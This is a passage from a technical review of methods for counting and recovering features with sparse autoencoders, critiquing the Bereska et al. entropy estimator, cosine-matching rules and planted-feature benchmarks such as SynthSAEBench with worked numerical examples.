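The last row makes the best case for F over a plain count of active latents. SAEs trained on real networks have many latents that hardly ever fire, and some of them are artefacts of training. Bereska and colleagues applied public SAEs to Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found that about 21,000 latents fired in one layer, while F was 5,600. (Their text and figure disagree about this layer. An F of 5,600 is about 11 effective features for each of the layer's 512 dimensions, but the figure's caption gives 10,000 features, or about 20 per dimension.)

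The reason for choosing order 1 over order 2 is less clear. Bereska and colleagues argue that only Shannon entropy has all the properties a feature count needs. They say it equals the shortest possible average code length, adds up over independent sets, changes smoothly, is largest when shares are equal, and increases whenever a feature is added. The last claim is false, because F falls from 5 to 1.6 if a sixth latent joins five equal ones and takes 90 per cent of the activation. The logarithm of every Hill number of positive order is also additive, smooth and largest when shares are equal, so code length is the only listed property that favours order 1.

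The code-length argument rests on Shannon's source coding theorem, which concerns symbols sent one at a time. Bereska and colleagues infer from it that F neurons are enough to carry the features without interference and that fewer are not. With fewer than F neurons, some features must overlap, because at least F latents are in use and N dimensions hold at most N perpendicular directions. But F neurons may be far too few, because features are not sent one at a time, and a feature that must never suffer interference needs its own perpendicular direction, however rarely it fires. The 1,000 word-like features described earlier would need 1,000 neurons, though their effective count is about 180.

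A value of ψ above 1 proves that the SAE's dictionary contains overlapping directions. We can conclude the same about the network only if the latents match its features, because feature splitting also produces extra directions. A value below 1 does not rule out superposition, even if the match is perfect.

Bereska and colleagues considered basing the count on the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which would show whether latents vary independently. They rejected the idea because such a matrix has rank at most N, so the count could never exceed the width. That limit holds for the layer's own activations but not for the latents, which have passed through a ReLU. In the earlier example of two features sharing one dimension, the readouts ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) have a covariance matrix of rank 2. A count based on the latents' covariance could therefore exceed the width. It could also treat two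 latents that always fire together as one, which F cannot do because it depends only on each latent's total.

### The test on 100 toy networks

To validate the estimator, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, each compressing 20 features into 5 units. The importance of feature i was 0.7ⁱ, so the loss weighted an error on the most important feature almost 900 times as heavily as the same error on the least important. Sparsity ranged from 0.001, where nearly every feature is active on every input, to 0.999. For each network, they then trained an SAE with 40 latents and an L1 coefficient of 0.1 on 10,000 activation samples.

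They compared two measures, the entropy count and the squared Frobenius norm per unit, with reference values derived from the toy networks' weights. When computed from those weights, both measures had a correlation of 0.99 ± 0.01 with the reference. When they used only the SAEs, the entropy count still had a correlation of 0.94 ± 0.02. The Frobenius measure computed from the SAE weights was on the wrong scale, as described earlier, and had a nonlinear relationship to the reference.

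The failure of the Frobenius measure is only weak evidence for entropy, because the measure had little chance of working on an SAE. If all 40 decoder columns had unit length, as they do in many SAEs, the Frobenius measure would be 40/5 = 8 for every network. A plain count of active latents or a Hill number of order 2 would have been a stronger baseline.

### What the reference values were

The reference cannot have been the planted count or the effective count of the planted features, because both were 20 in all 100 networks and correlation with a constant is undefined. For the same reason, an estimator that always returned the correct planted count would have no defined correlation with any reference.

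Bereska and colleagues describe the reference as superposition measured directly from the toy network's weight matrix W. They point to WᵀW, where large off-diagonal entries indicate interference between features, and they expect superposition to range from 1 (5 features in 5 units) to 4 (20 features in 5 units). They give no separate formula for the reference and do not say how they turned weights into shares for the entropy count.

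If the reference were one of the two weight-based measures, that measure would correlate with it at exactly 1, but the reported figure is 0.99 for both. The description doesn't settle whether 0.99 is the correlation between the two measures, each checked against the other, or whether the reference is a third quantity based on WᵀW.

A natural way to apply the entropy formula to W is to use the length of each feature's direction as its share. A perfect SAE with unit-length decoder columns would give the same answer, apart from shrinkage from the penalty, because each latent's activation would be the feature's value times the length of its direction, and the features have equal average values. If the formula is applied this way, the drop from 0.99 to 0.94 shows how much the SAE step distorts the result.

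It would not show that the reference is a count of represented features, because lengths do not depend on the angles between directions and no decoder has to recover the features. ψ resembles the overcompleteness ratio in this respect. That ratio is the number of features divided by the number of dimensions, and Shi and colleagues list it among the quantities called capacity. They point out that it does not by itself specify whether the features can be recovered.

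The reference also depends on how well the toy networks were trained. At a sparsity of 0.999, each feature is active on only about one input in a thousand, so a network learns it slowly. Bereska and colleagues say they trained to convergence, but the least important features add so little to the loss that their directions would be the last to settle. The SAEs also had little data to learn from at this sparsity. If the 10,000 samples were as sparse as the training data, only about 200 of them contained any active feature, and each feature appeared about 10 times.

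A more serious problem is that the correlation may reflect sparsity rather than superposition. Sparsity was the only setting that Bereska and colleagues deliberately varied across the 100 networks, and superposition increases with it. Any quantity that increases with sparsity will therefore correlate with the reference, whether or not it depends on how the network arranges its features. Sparser inputs might change the entropy of an SAE's latents even if W stayed the same. An experimenter could test this by comparing networks that have the same sparsity but represent different numbers of features, or by training SAEs on a single network while changing only the sparsity of its inputs.

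### Correlation without calibration

A correlation of 0.94 means that the estimates lie close to a straight line when plotted against the reference, but that line could have any positive slope and any intercept. The table gives two made-up estimators that both correlate perfectly with the reference.

| Reference, features per unit | Estimator that halves it | Estimator that adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
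| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |

The first estimator detects no superposition in a network with two features per unit. The second detects superposition in a network that has none, giving a count of 25 features where the experimenter planted 20. Since Bereska and colleagues define superposition as ψ above 1, an error in scale or offset can change whether a layer is classified as being in superposition.

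To test calibration, they would have had to report the slope and intercept of that line, or the average difference between estimate and reference. They criticise the Frobenius measure for having the wrong scale, but report only the correlation for their own.

Even after calibration, the measure would be fairly rough for a single network. If the reference values were spread evenly between 1 and 4 and the correlation were 0.94, predictions from the best-fitting line would typically be off by about 0.3 features per unit, or about 1.5 features in a layer of 5 units.

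### Changing the penalty, the network and the dictionary

Bereska and colleagues repeated the test with L1 coefficients from 0.001 to 10, toy networks with 8 to 32 input features, and dictionaries from 2 to 32 times the width of the layer. The correlation stayed high in most of these settings. It fell in several others:

- At an L1 coefficient of 10, the penalty suppressed latents that the SAE needed.
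- The smallest dictionaries had too few latents. In a layer of 5 units, a dictionary of twice the width has 10 latents, so ψ cannot exceed 2 even if the network represents all 20 features.
- The largest dictionaries allowed features to split.
- Some toy networks were too small or too large to train reliably.

Two of these failures push F in a known direction. Missing latents lower it and splitting raises it.

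The correlation can stay stable even if the count changes. If a larger dictionary doubled F for every network, for example, the correlation would be the same. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that absolute counts vary with the SAE's design. In a separate test on a network trained on parity tasks, F kept growing with the dictionary when the penalty was weak. A researcher studying a real network has to choose a penalty and a dictionary size without a reference count to check the result against.

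### Comparing networks instead of counting features

The first of Bereska and colleagues' two replies to these difficulties is that the failures in the sweeps come from the toy networks or from SAE training, not from the measure. This is a fair defense of the entropy formula, which gives the correct effective count if the latents match the features. But the estimator can't be run without an SAE. When the features are planted, an experimenter can tell whether a wrong count comes from splitting, merging or missing latents. On a real network the only output is F, which includes all these errors.

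Their second reply is that the measure is meant for comparisons. They advise against reading F as a literal number of features, except perhaps in tightly constrained cases such as their compiled transformers, and recommend comparing networks analysed with identical SAE settings. This removes errors that affect every network in the same proportion. Errors from splitting and merging may not cancel, because they depend on which features fire together and how often. In the merging example, F falls from 5 to 3.95 when two features begin to fire together, so a comparison would show a drop of 21 per cent even though the network still has five directions for five features.

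Two SAEs with identical settings can also balance reconstruction against sparsity differently if their networks' activations differ in scale. The squared reconstruction error grows with the square of the activations, while the L1 penalty grows in direct proportion to them. If one network's activations are half as large as another's, a coefficient of 0.1 has the same effect on it as 0.2 would have on the other. The experimenter has to bring the activations to a common scale for the same coefficient to set the same balance in both SAEs.

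These problems affect the paper's main application, which is a comparison. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. If so, training on such inputs should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that it sometimes increased it. F rose to as much as twice its starting value in image classifiers with two classes, and fell by as much as 60 per cent in those with ten. In the deeper layers of ResNet-18, a standard image network, F rose up to fourfold. All the SAEs in these experiments had four latents per unit, so ψ could not exceed 4, and F could have quadrupled only if ψ started at 1 or below.

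*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* reports a consistent decrease, but in toy networks and with the Frobenius measure. One of its experiments used planted features, so we can work out what the entropy count would be. The data had 30 strong features, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. At sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90, ordinary training kept all 100 features and adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. If a perfect SAE were applied to these networks, and all the directions they kept were equally long, adversarial training would lower F from 41 to 30, or by 27 per cent, even though it cut the number of features kept by 70 per cent.

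F at least changes in the correct direction in that case, but it can also change in the wrong one. A network that represents 50 equally strong features has an F of 50, which is higher than the ordinarily trained network's F of 41, even though the ordinarily trained network represents twice as many features.

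## Matching learned directions to planted ones

The entropy count can be right even if every SAE latent points in the wrong direction, because it does not compare the latents with the features. With planted features, an experimenter can make that comparison and report a recovery rate, the share of planted features that at least one latent matches. The recovery rate depends heavily on how a match is defined.

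### From cosines to a recovery rate

Most matching rules use the cosine between a planted direction and a latent's decoder column. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. For each planted feature, the experimenter finds the latent with the highest cosine. They then average these best cosines or count how many pass a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 allows an angle of up to 26 degrees, and 0.8 allows up to 37.

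An average can hide features that the SAE has missed completely. The table compares two made-up dictionaries on ten planted features.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Best cosines | 1.00 for seven features, 0.35 for three | 0.805 for all ten |
| Mean best cosine | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Recovery rate at a threshold of 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Recovery rate at a threshold of 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |

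Dictionary A contains seven of the ten planted features exactly and nothing like the other three, while dictionary B has a rough version of all ten. The mean best cosine is the same for both, and raising the recovery threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 changes which one looks better. A histogram of the best cosines would show the difference.

Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on planted data with three random seeds. The mean best cosine differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds, but 55 per cent of the features passed the recovery threshold with some seeds and failed it with others. Both results can hold because the mean best cosine equals the recovery rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. It therefore hardly changes when many features have best cosines close to one threshold and cross it in both directions.

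The average cosine can also be fairly high when no SAE recovers the full dictionary. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on planted features and required a cosine of 0.95 to count a feature as recovered. None of the SAEs recovered the full dictionary, although they reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. The median best cosine was between 0.5 and 0.7.

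If the threshold is too low, one latent can match two features. A latent midway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and a higher cosine if the directions are closer together. Tajfar and Tajfar prove that a latent can match at most one feature if the threshold is above cos(θ/2), where θ is the smallest angle between any two planted directions, ignoring sign. A threshold of 0.9 meets this condition if the cosine between every two planted directions is within ±0.62, and a threshold of 0.8 meets it if they are all within ±0.28. Among the 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues planted, the closest pair should have a cosine of about 0.49, so no latent can match two features at 0.9. At 0.8, each feature has about 14 neighbours close enough for one latent to match both the feature and the neighbour.

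Experimenters also have to decide whether to ignore the sign of the cosine. Many do, because a direction and its opposite lie on the same line. No threshold can then separate two antipodal features, because any latent that matches one matches the other equally well. Tajfar and Tajfar found this problem in an earlier rule for choosing the threshold, which used signed cosines to measure how close the planted features were to each other but unsigned cosines to match them to latents.

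### What a random dictionary scores

Even a dictionary that has learned nothing has some latent closest to each feature. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match has a cosine of roughly 0.35 (0.34 if the sign counts and 0.36 if it does not). A mean best cosine of 0.35 in this setting therefore means that the SAE has recovered none of the features, not a third of them.

*Dictionary learning* (2018) gives a bound that can be used to check quickly whether a match could be due to chance. The probability that a random direction in d dimensions has a cosine with a fixed direction larger than τ in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−dτ²/2). With K latents, the expected number of chance matches falls below one once τ exceeds √(2 ln(2K)/d), which is 0.42 for 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions. The bound is a little loose, but researchers can safely treat cosines well above this threshold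 as not due to chance.

The chance level depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of latents. The table gives exact values for random dictionaries of three sizes: the size Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for their benchmark, the size Korznikov and colleagues used, and the size Bal used on the network that kept 22 of its 32 features.

| Dimensions | Latents | Median best cosine, ignoring sign | Share of features above 0.8 | Share of features above 0.9 |
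|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 4,096 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 128 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.11 |

In eight dimensions, 128 random directions are dense enough that most features lie close to one by chance. A random dictionary would count as recovering 71 per cent of the features at a threshold of 0.8, and 11 per cent even at 0.9.

### One-to-one matching and agreement in firing

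Matching each feature to its best latent can assign the same latent to several features. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, prevents this by finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity.

Suppose two planted directions have a cosine of 0.7 with each other and the SAE has one latent midway between them. The latent's cosine with each is 0.92, so the best-cosine rule with a threshold of 0.9 counts both features as recovered. One-to-one matching assigns the latent to one feature and matches the other to a different latent, perhaps one with a cosine of 0.35. It counts only one feature as recovered, and the mean cosine drops from 0.92 to 0.64.

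Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the mean cosine after Hungarian matching, which they call the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the same kind of score on planted dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 features. The mean covers only matched pairs, so it leaves out some features if there are fewer latents than features. The recommended SAE for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so three quarters of the features would have no matching latent even with a perfect MCC of 1. Their documentation describes a score of 1 as perfect recovery of all features, which is true only if the SAE has at least one latent per feature.

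An SAE latent should match its feature's direction and also fire when the feature is active. For each latent, the benchmark measures precision (the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active), recall (the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires) and F1, their harmonic mean. If a feature is active on 1,000 inputs and the latent fires on 800, of which 600 contain the feature, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67.

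*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that F1 pairs each latent with the feature whose activity correlates best with its own, whereas MCC pairs them by direction. The two scores can therefore compare the same latent with different features. F1 also lets several latents share a feature. If 100 latents all copied one planted feature perfectly, their average F1 would be 1. The benchmark therefore also reports uniqueness, the share of latents that track different features, which would be 0.01 in this example.

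The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two types of SAE. With 25 latents active per input, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's Matching Pursuit SAEs had a higher MCC than their L1 SAEs (0.69 against 0.60) but a lower F1 (0.45 against 0.56). The Matching Pursuit latents pointed closer to the planted directions but fired at the wrong times more often.

### Estimating the planted number from the dictionary size

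Matching rules need the planted features, so they can't be used on a real network. But a signal that reliably showed when a dictionary had the right size, without needing the features, would also give the number of features. Researchers can look for such signals on planted data.

Planted tests are much older than SAEs. K-SVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2006, alternates between finding a sparse code for each sample and updating the learned directions one by one. Its inventors tested it on 50 random directions in 20 dimensions, using 1,500 samples that each combined three of the directions. They counted a planted direction as recovered only if its cosine with a learned one was above 0.99, a far stricter rule than most SAE studies use. K-SVD recovered more planted directions than the two older algorithms they compared it with. But it requires the dictionary size in advance, and *Dictionary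 learning* points out that all the popular algorithms do too.

That paper also works out what happens when the number of learned directions is wrong. With one too few, the best possible result contains all but two of the planted directions, plus one halfway between the missing two. With one too many, the most useful extra direction is a blend of two features that often occur together. It replaces the two real directions on some of the samples that contain both features, which makes the estimates of those directions less accurate.

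The paper's method therefore changes the dictionary's size during training. When two learned directions are too similar, it merges them or deletes the less used one. It also deletes directions that samples use no more often than noise would explain. To find missing directions, it trains a few candidates on the residuals, the parts of the samples that the dictionary fails to reproduce, and adds a candidate if the residuals line up with it more often than noise would. New directions get several iterations to settle before they can be deleted. In a test with the correct size held fixed, replacing redundant directions with such candidates recovered the full dictionary within 55 iterations every time. Without replacement, the algorithm still missed about 1 per cent of the directions after 100 iterations.

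Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, brought the question to SAEs in an interim report in 2022, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They planted 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. About 5 features were active on an average input, some much more often than others, with values between 0 and 1. They then trained L1 SAEs of many sizes with many penalty strengths, and scored each one by its mean max cosine similarity (MMCS):

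MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(d_j, f_g)

Here G is the number of planted directions, f_g is a planted direction and d_j is a decoder column. This is the mean best cosine described above, with the sign kept.

With 512 latents, the SAEs recovered the planted features for penalty coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.3. They also recovered nearly all of them with dictionaries up to eight times too large. Sharkey and his co-authors were slightly surprised that such a simple method worked, since an SAE might have reconstructed the data well from the wrong directions. The MMCS declined only slowly as dictionary size increased, but this is partly because it ignores every latent that is not the best match for some feature, so surplus latents and duplicates do not lower it. Sharkey and his co-authors acknowledged that the score does not detect redundant copies.

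They proposed three signals that do not need the planted features:

- **Dead latents.** Latents that never fire almost never appeared while the dictionary had at most 512 latents. They appeared when the dictionary was larger or the penalty too strong.
- **Flat losses.** As the penalty increased, the reconstruction loss stayed level over the range in which recovery was good and then jumped.
- **Agreement between dictionaries.** Two SAEs with different starting points should learn the same directions if both have found the real ones. The authors computed the MMCS between each dictionary and all larger ones, and expected it to peak when the smaller one had the right size.

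The third signal rests on their argument that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. A dictionary that is too small has to learn combinations of features, or only the most common features, which differ from the directions in a larger dictionary. A dictionary that is too large finds all the features but also has surplus latents that match nothing in particular. On the planted data, agreement did peak near 512 latents.

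The peak appears because surplus latents lower the mean agreement between dictionaries, as a simple calculation shows. Assume that any dictionary with at least 512 latents learns all the features and that its surplus latents stay at random directions. A dictionary of 512 latents then has a mean agreement of 1 with a larger one. Between dictionaries of 1,024 and 2,048 latents, half of the smaller dictionary matches perfectly and the rest matches by chance with a cosine of about 0.22, so the mean is 0.61. Between 2,048 and 4,096 it is 0.42. A count would be more informative than the mean, because the number of latents with a near-perfect partner stays at 512, the planted count, while the mean keeps falling.

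None of the signals gave a clear answer on a language model with 31 million parameters. In the layer shown in the report, no latents died even in a dictionary of 102,400 latents, and agreement never exceeded about 0.4. That figure could mean all the latents matched weakly, or about 30 per cent matched perfectly and the others were at the chance level. The authors cautiously suggested that the model might have more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving a number because many readers took it too seriously. He also strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough.

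Readers of the Conjecture report raised several objections in the comments:

- Charlie Steiner thought two features per dimension was too easy a test. Sharkey agreed that real networks probably have features that interfere much more strongly.
- Steiner also asked why larger dictionaries needed a higher penalty coefficient, and guessed that the code divided the penalty by the number of latents. It did, so the apparent interaction between penalty and size came from the code.
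- Another reader noticed that the procedure for correlating features only correlated their probabilities of firing. Once those were set, the presence of one feature carried no information about another. Sharkey confirmed this, so the test did not cover features that fire together.
- A group of readers asked for histograms of the cosines in place of means, because a middling mean could reflect either partial matches everywhere or a mixture of hits and misses.
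- One reader suggested training on data without many features, such as a mixture of a dozen Gaussians, to see whether the method would report features that were not there. The report contains no such test.

In *Minor sparse coding update* (early 2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge answered the first objection by planting 512 features in 64 dimensions, with frequencies that followed a power law. They kept dead latents and agreement as signals and dropped the flat losses. They very tentatively estimated that a 64-unit layer of a tiny language model has between 512 and 1,024 features.

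*[Replication] Conjecture's sparse coding in small transformers*, a replication from the same year, supplied the histograms, using a 128-unit layer of another very small language model. The cosines between dictionaries fell into two groups, one close to 1 and the other between about 0.25 and 0.4. A simulation by Robert Huben showed that random directions would produce the lower group. The falling mean had therefore combined two populations, as in the calculation above.

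The number of close matches did not level off as dictionary size increased, unlike in the calculation. Most latents in a dictionary of 512 had a near-identical partner in larger dictionaries. Most latents in a dictionary of 2,048 had none, but the number that did was higher than for 512. Agreement between dictionaries therefore did not give the total number of features in this layer, though it did identify latents that reappeared across dictionaries. The replication also stopped dividing the penalty by dictionary size, after which one coefficient worked for a wide range of sizes.

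Two SAEs trained on the same data with the same loss can also agree because they make the same mistake, and more training would not fix this. For example, both may merge two features that always fire together, and they will then agree perfectly on the merged latent. Agreement therefore shows only that the data and the loss favour a direction, not that the direction is a feature. The 2022 planted data could not reveal this problem because its features fired independently.

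Later planted tests have examined these signals in more detail but have not settled on a method for real networks. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) measures how consistent SAEs are with one another as their width grows past the number of planted features. It takes its planted directions from a trained Gemma Scope SAE instead of sampling them at random, which should make their geometry more realistic. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies dead latents in SAEs with exactly as many latents as planted features, and varies a constant offset in one dimension of the activations. If such an offset can kill latents by itself, a researcher needs to rule it out before taking dead latents as a sign that the dictionary is too large.

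### Whether a matched direction counts as found

An SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights, so a latent's decoder direction can match a planted feature even if the latent never fires for that feature. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the encoder from the decoder because a trained encoder may produce a worse sparse code than the same dictionary allows.

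Bal tested whether matched latents respond to their features, using the network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and keeps 22 of them. The SAEs had 128 latents, and a feature counted as recovered if its highest absolute cosine similarity with any learned direction was at least 0.90. The table gives averages over three seeds, with recovery as a share of the 22 kept features.

| SAE | L0 | Reconstruction loss | Recovery rate |
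|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |

For both types, SAEs that reconstructed activations better recovered fewer features, so choosing the SAE with the lowest loss would have meant choosing the one that recovered the fewest. The small number of dimensions helps explain this. Eight suitable directions are enough to build any activation in eight dimensions, so an SAE that can use nine or thirteen latents at once can reconstruct activations well without aligning those latents with the features.

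The lowest recovery rates are also no better than chance. A random dictionary of this size would recover 11 per cent of the features on average, the same as the TopK SAE with k = 13. Bal reports no random baseline, so the figure looks like partial success.

Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the length of a feature's direction, so the rule can count features as recovered even when the network dropped them. In a later run with k = 4, the SAE recovered all 22 features that the network kept, but 24 of the 32 planted features met the threshold. The two extra matches must come from the ten features whose directions had shrunk to almost zero length. A random dictionary would match about one of those ten.

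For the interventions, Bal used the latent that best matched each of the 22 features. In the ablation test, Bal gave the SAE activations from inputs on which only the target feature was active, set the latent to zero, and passed the reconstruction through the network's output stage. Bal then compared the drop in the target feature with the average change in all the others. In the steering test, Bal forced the latent on when the target feature was absent and measured the rise in that feature.

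With k = 4, ablating the matched latent typically changed the target feature about 169 times as much as the other features. Two of the 22 latents had no effect, although their cosines were above 0.9999. With k = 13, which Bal chose to produce a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 had no effect. In all of these cases, the latent never fired in 500 samples that contained the feature.

In the abstract, Bal describes the 17 features whose latents did not respond as 77 per cent of those that passed the recovery bar. This can't be right, because only about 11 per cent of the 22 features, or two or three, passed the bar with k = 13. Of the 17, Bal names only one that passed, with a cosine of 0.92. Most of the others were poor matches to begin with, so it is unsurprising that their latents did not respond.

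A rerun with fully deterministic code gives a more useful comparison. With k = 4, the SAE again recovered all 22 features, with 2 inert matches. With k = 13, it recovered 18, with 3 inert matches. Bal attributes the change from the earlier run to training reaching different weights. But the three earlier seeds had a mean recovery rate of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so the rerun's rate of 0.82 (18 of 22) is far outside their range and needs a better explanation. This is a small study by one independent researcher, with one seed for each SAE in the rerun, and its exact rates are unlikely to carry over to other settings.

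The cause of the five inert matches in the rerun is clearer. Each involved an antipodal pair, such as features 1 and 8, whose directions in the network have a cosine of −0.9998. In the SAE with k = 4, latent 78 lies along their shared axis, so it is the best match for both by unsigned cosine. The latent points the same way as feature 1 and fired on every sample that contained that feature. Feature 8 makes the encoder's input to the latent negative, and latents can't take negative values, so the latent stays at zero. Training the SAE better would only bring the latent's unsigned cosine with feature 8 closer to 1.

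Bal concludes that latent 78 cannot be used to monitor feature 8 but can be used to steer it. Forcing the latent to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, raised feature 8 about 310 times as much as it changed the others. But the monitoring failure may come from the matching rule, which keeps only the latent with the largest unsigned cosine, so it would overlook another latent that pointed along feature 8 with a cosine of 0.999. If the SAE reconstructs feature 8 at all, other latents probably fire for it, but Bal does not report which ones.

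Keeping the sign of the cosine would avoid the false match. Latent 78 would then have a cosine of −0.9997 with feature 8, and the experimenter would either match feature 8 to a different latent or count the feature as missed. Bal also recommends checking how often each matched latent fires when its feature is present. This check takes a single pass through the encoder and would have revealed all five inert matches before any intervention.

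## How much of a planted dictionary current autoencoders recover

Two studies from 2026 tested modern SAE designs on thousands of planted features, whereas Bal had planted 32. Both found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions, but their results differ on which designs recover the most planted features.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Most earlier planted tests had about two features per dimension, while SAEs for language models often have 32 to 256 latents per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues wanted a test closer to practice, so they planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active per input. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active, both of which are unknown for a real model. *Sparse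 but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs with the wrong L0 learn mixtures of features, so setting L0 correctly removes one known source of error.

In the simpler of two settings, all features fired equally often. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 planted directions. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of them, although their explained variance reached about 0.67. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

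In the second setting, firing probabilities ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. Matryoshka found slightly more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones.

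Korznikov and colleagues report the 7 to 9 per cent in their abstract, but the failure with equal firing rates is more serious. Every feature in that setting fired about 6,000 times per million samples, which should be often enough to learn it. In the second setting, the rarest features may have appeared too rarely. The features missed there also make up a smaller share of all firings than of all features. The most common 8 per cent of features produce about 55 per cent of firings, and the most common 43 per cent produce almost 99 per cent.

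### High explained variance from the wrong directions

On this data, an untrained dictionary of random directions would come close to an explained variance of 0.67. Among 3,200 random directions, the 20 with the largest inner products with the activation each have a cosine of about 0.28 with it. When the SAE adds them up, the parts that point along the activation accumulate, while the errors point in different directions and partly cancel. With a suitable common scale, the sum reproduces roughly 63 per cent of the variance.

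With the same simple encoder, the true directions would explain only slightly more of the variance, roughly 70 per cent, because interference means the encoder activates about two wrong features for every right one. The measured 0.67 lies between these two estimates. Explained variance therefore barely distinguishes a perfect dictionary from a random one in this test, and training to lower the reconstruction error only weakly favours the true directions.

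Korznikov and colleagues also examined reconstruction on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. A BatchTopK SAE whose decoder directions stayed at random values throughout training had an explained variance of 0.43, against 0.85 for a fully trained one. (The calculation above would give 0.41 if the activations were spread evenly over all directions, which they are not.)

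In a milder version of the experiment, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Explained variance rose to 0.79. The chance that a given direction in 2,304 dimensions lies that close to any of the starting points is less than one in 10³⁰⁰, so this SAE almost certainly could not contain any particular feature's direction, yet it reproduced most of the variance.

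Ordinary training can begin in a similar way. A JumpReLU SAE with trainable directions reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5 per cent of its training, when most of its directions were still close to where they had started. Its final explained variance was 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs reduce most of their loss by making small adjustments to a large random dictionary, but they do not claim to have confirmed this.

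Theory gives no general reason to expect better recovery. Shi and colleagues point out that good reconstruction and sparsity do not establish that a learned dictionary is the one that generated the data. Theoretical guarantees of recovery hold only for particular training objectives and data. In one analysis they review, recovery occurs only within a narrow range of sparsity.

### Why TopK did better

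TopK's success shows that an SAE can find the planted features in the data with equal firing rates, so the other three designs must have failed because of their sparsity rules or their training.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to the sparsity rule. TopK allows exactly 20 latents on every input, and they argue that this leaves training less room to find alternative representations than the softer limits of the other designs do. But each feature in the data fired independently, so the number of active features varied, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and equalled 20 on only about one input in eleven. BatchTopK matches this variation better than TopK because it can use more latents on some inputs than on others. So if the hard limit helps, it probably does so by helping training find the right directions.

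Starting a BatchTopK SAE at the true directions could test this. If training left them in place, the difficulty would be finding the solution, whereas if they drifted away, a different dictionary would have a lower loss.

Training details could also explain the failures. Korznikov and colleagues give the number of samples, the learning rate and the batch size for their Gemma experiments, but not for the synthetic ones. They do not mention an auxiliary loss, a common addition that trains latents that have stopped firing. Without this information, it is hard to tell whether BatchTopK is unable to recover the features or only failed to do so in these runs.

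The researchers doubt that their TopK result matters for real models. On Gemma, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts scored about as well as fully trained ones, as with the other designs, and the researchers conclude that the strong synthetic result is an artefact of the simplified set-up. This does not follow, because their paper mainly argues that scores on real activations do not reveal whether an SAE has found the features. If that is right, a TopK SAE could recover many of Gemma's features and still score no higher than its frozen counterpart.

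### How SynthSAEBench generates its data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to resemble a language model more closely. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active on an average input. Base firing probabilities fall with the square root of a feature's rank, from 0.4 for the most common to 0.0005 for the rarest, and the average strength of an active feature falls from 5 to 4 over the same range.

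The generator uses a Gaussian copula to make some features fire together without changing how often each one fires. It draws correlated Gaussian numbers, one per feature, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Feature i fires when its number exceeds a threshold, which is set so that this happens with probability pᵢ. For a firing probability of 0.05, the threshold is 1.645.

The correlations don't change the distribution of any single number, so each feature still fires with probability pᵢ. They affect only which features fire together. Two features that each fire with probability 0.05 would fire together on 0.25 per cent of samples if they were independent, and on about 0.31 per cent if their numbers had a correlation of 0.05. Most pairs in the benchmark have correlations of about this size, positive or negative.

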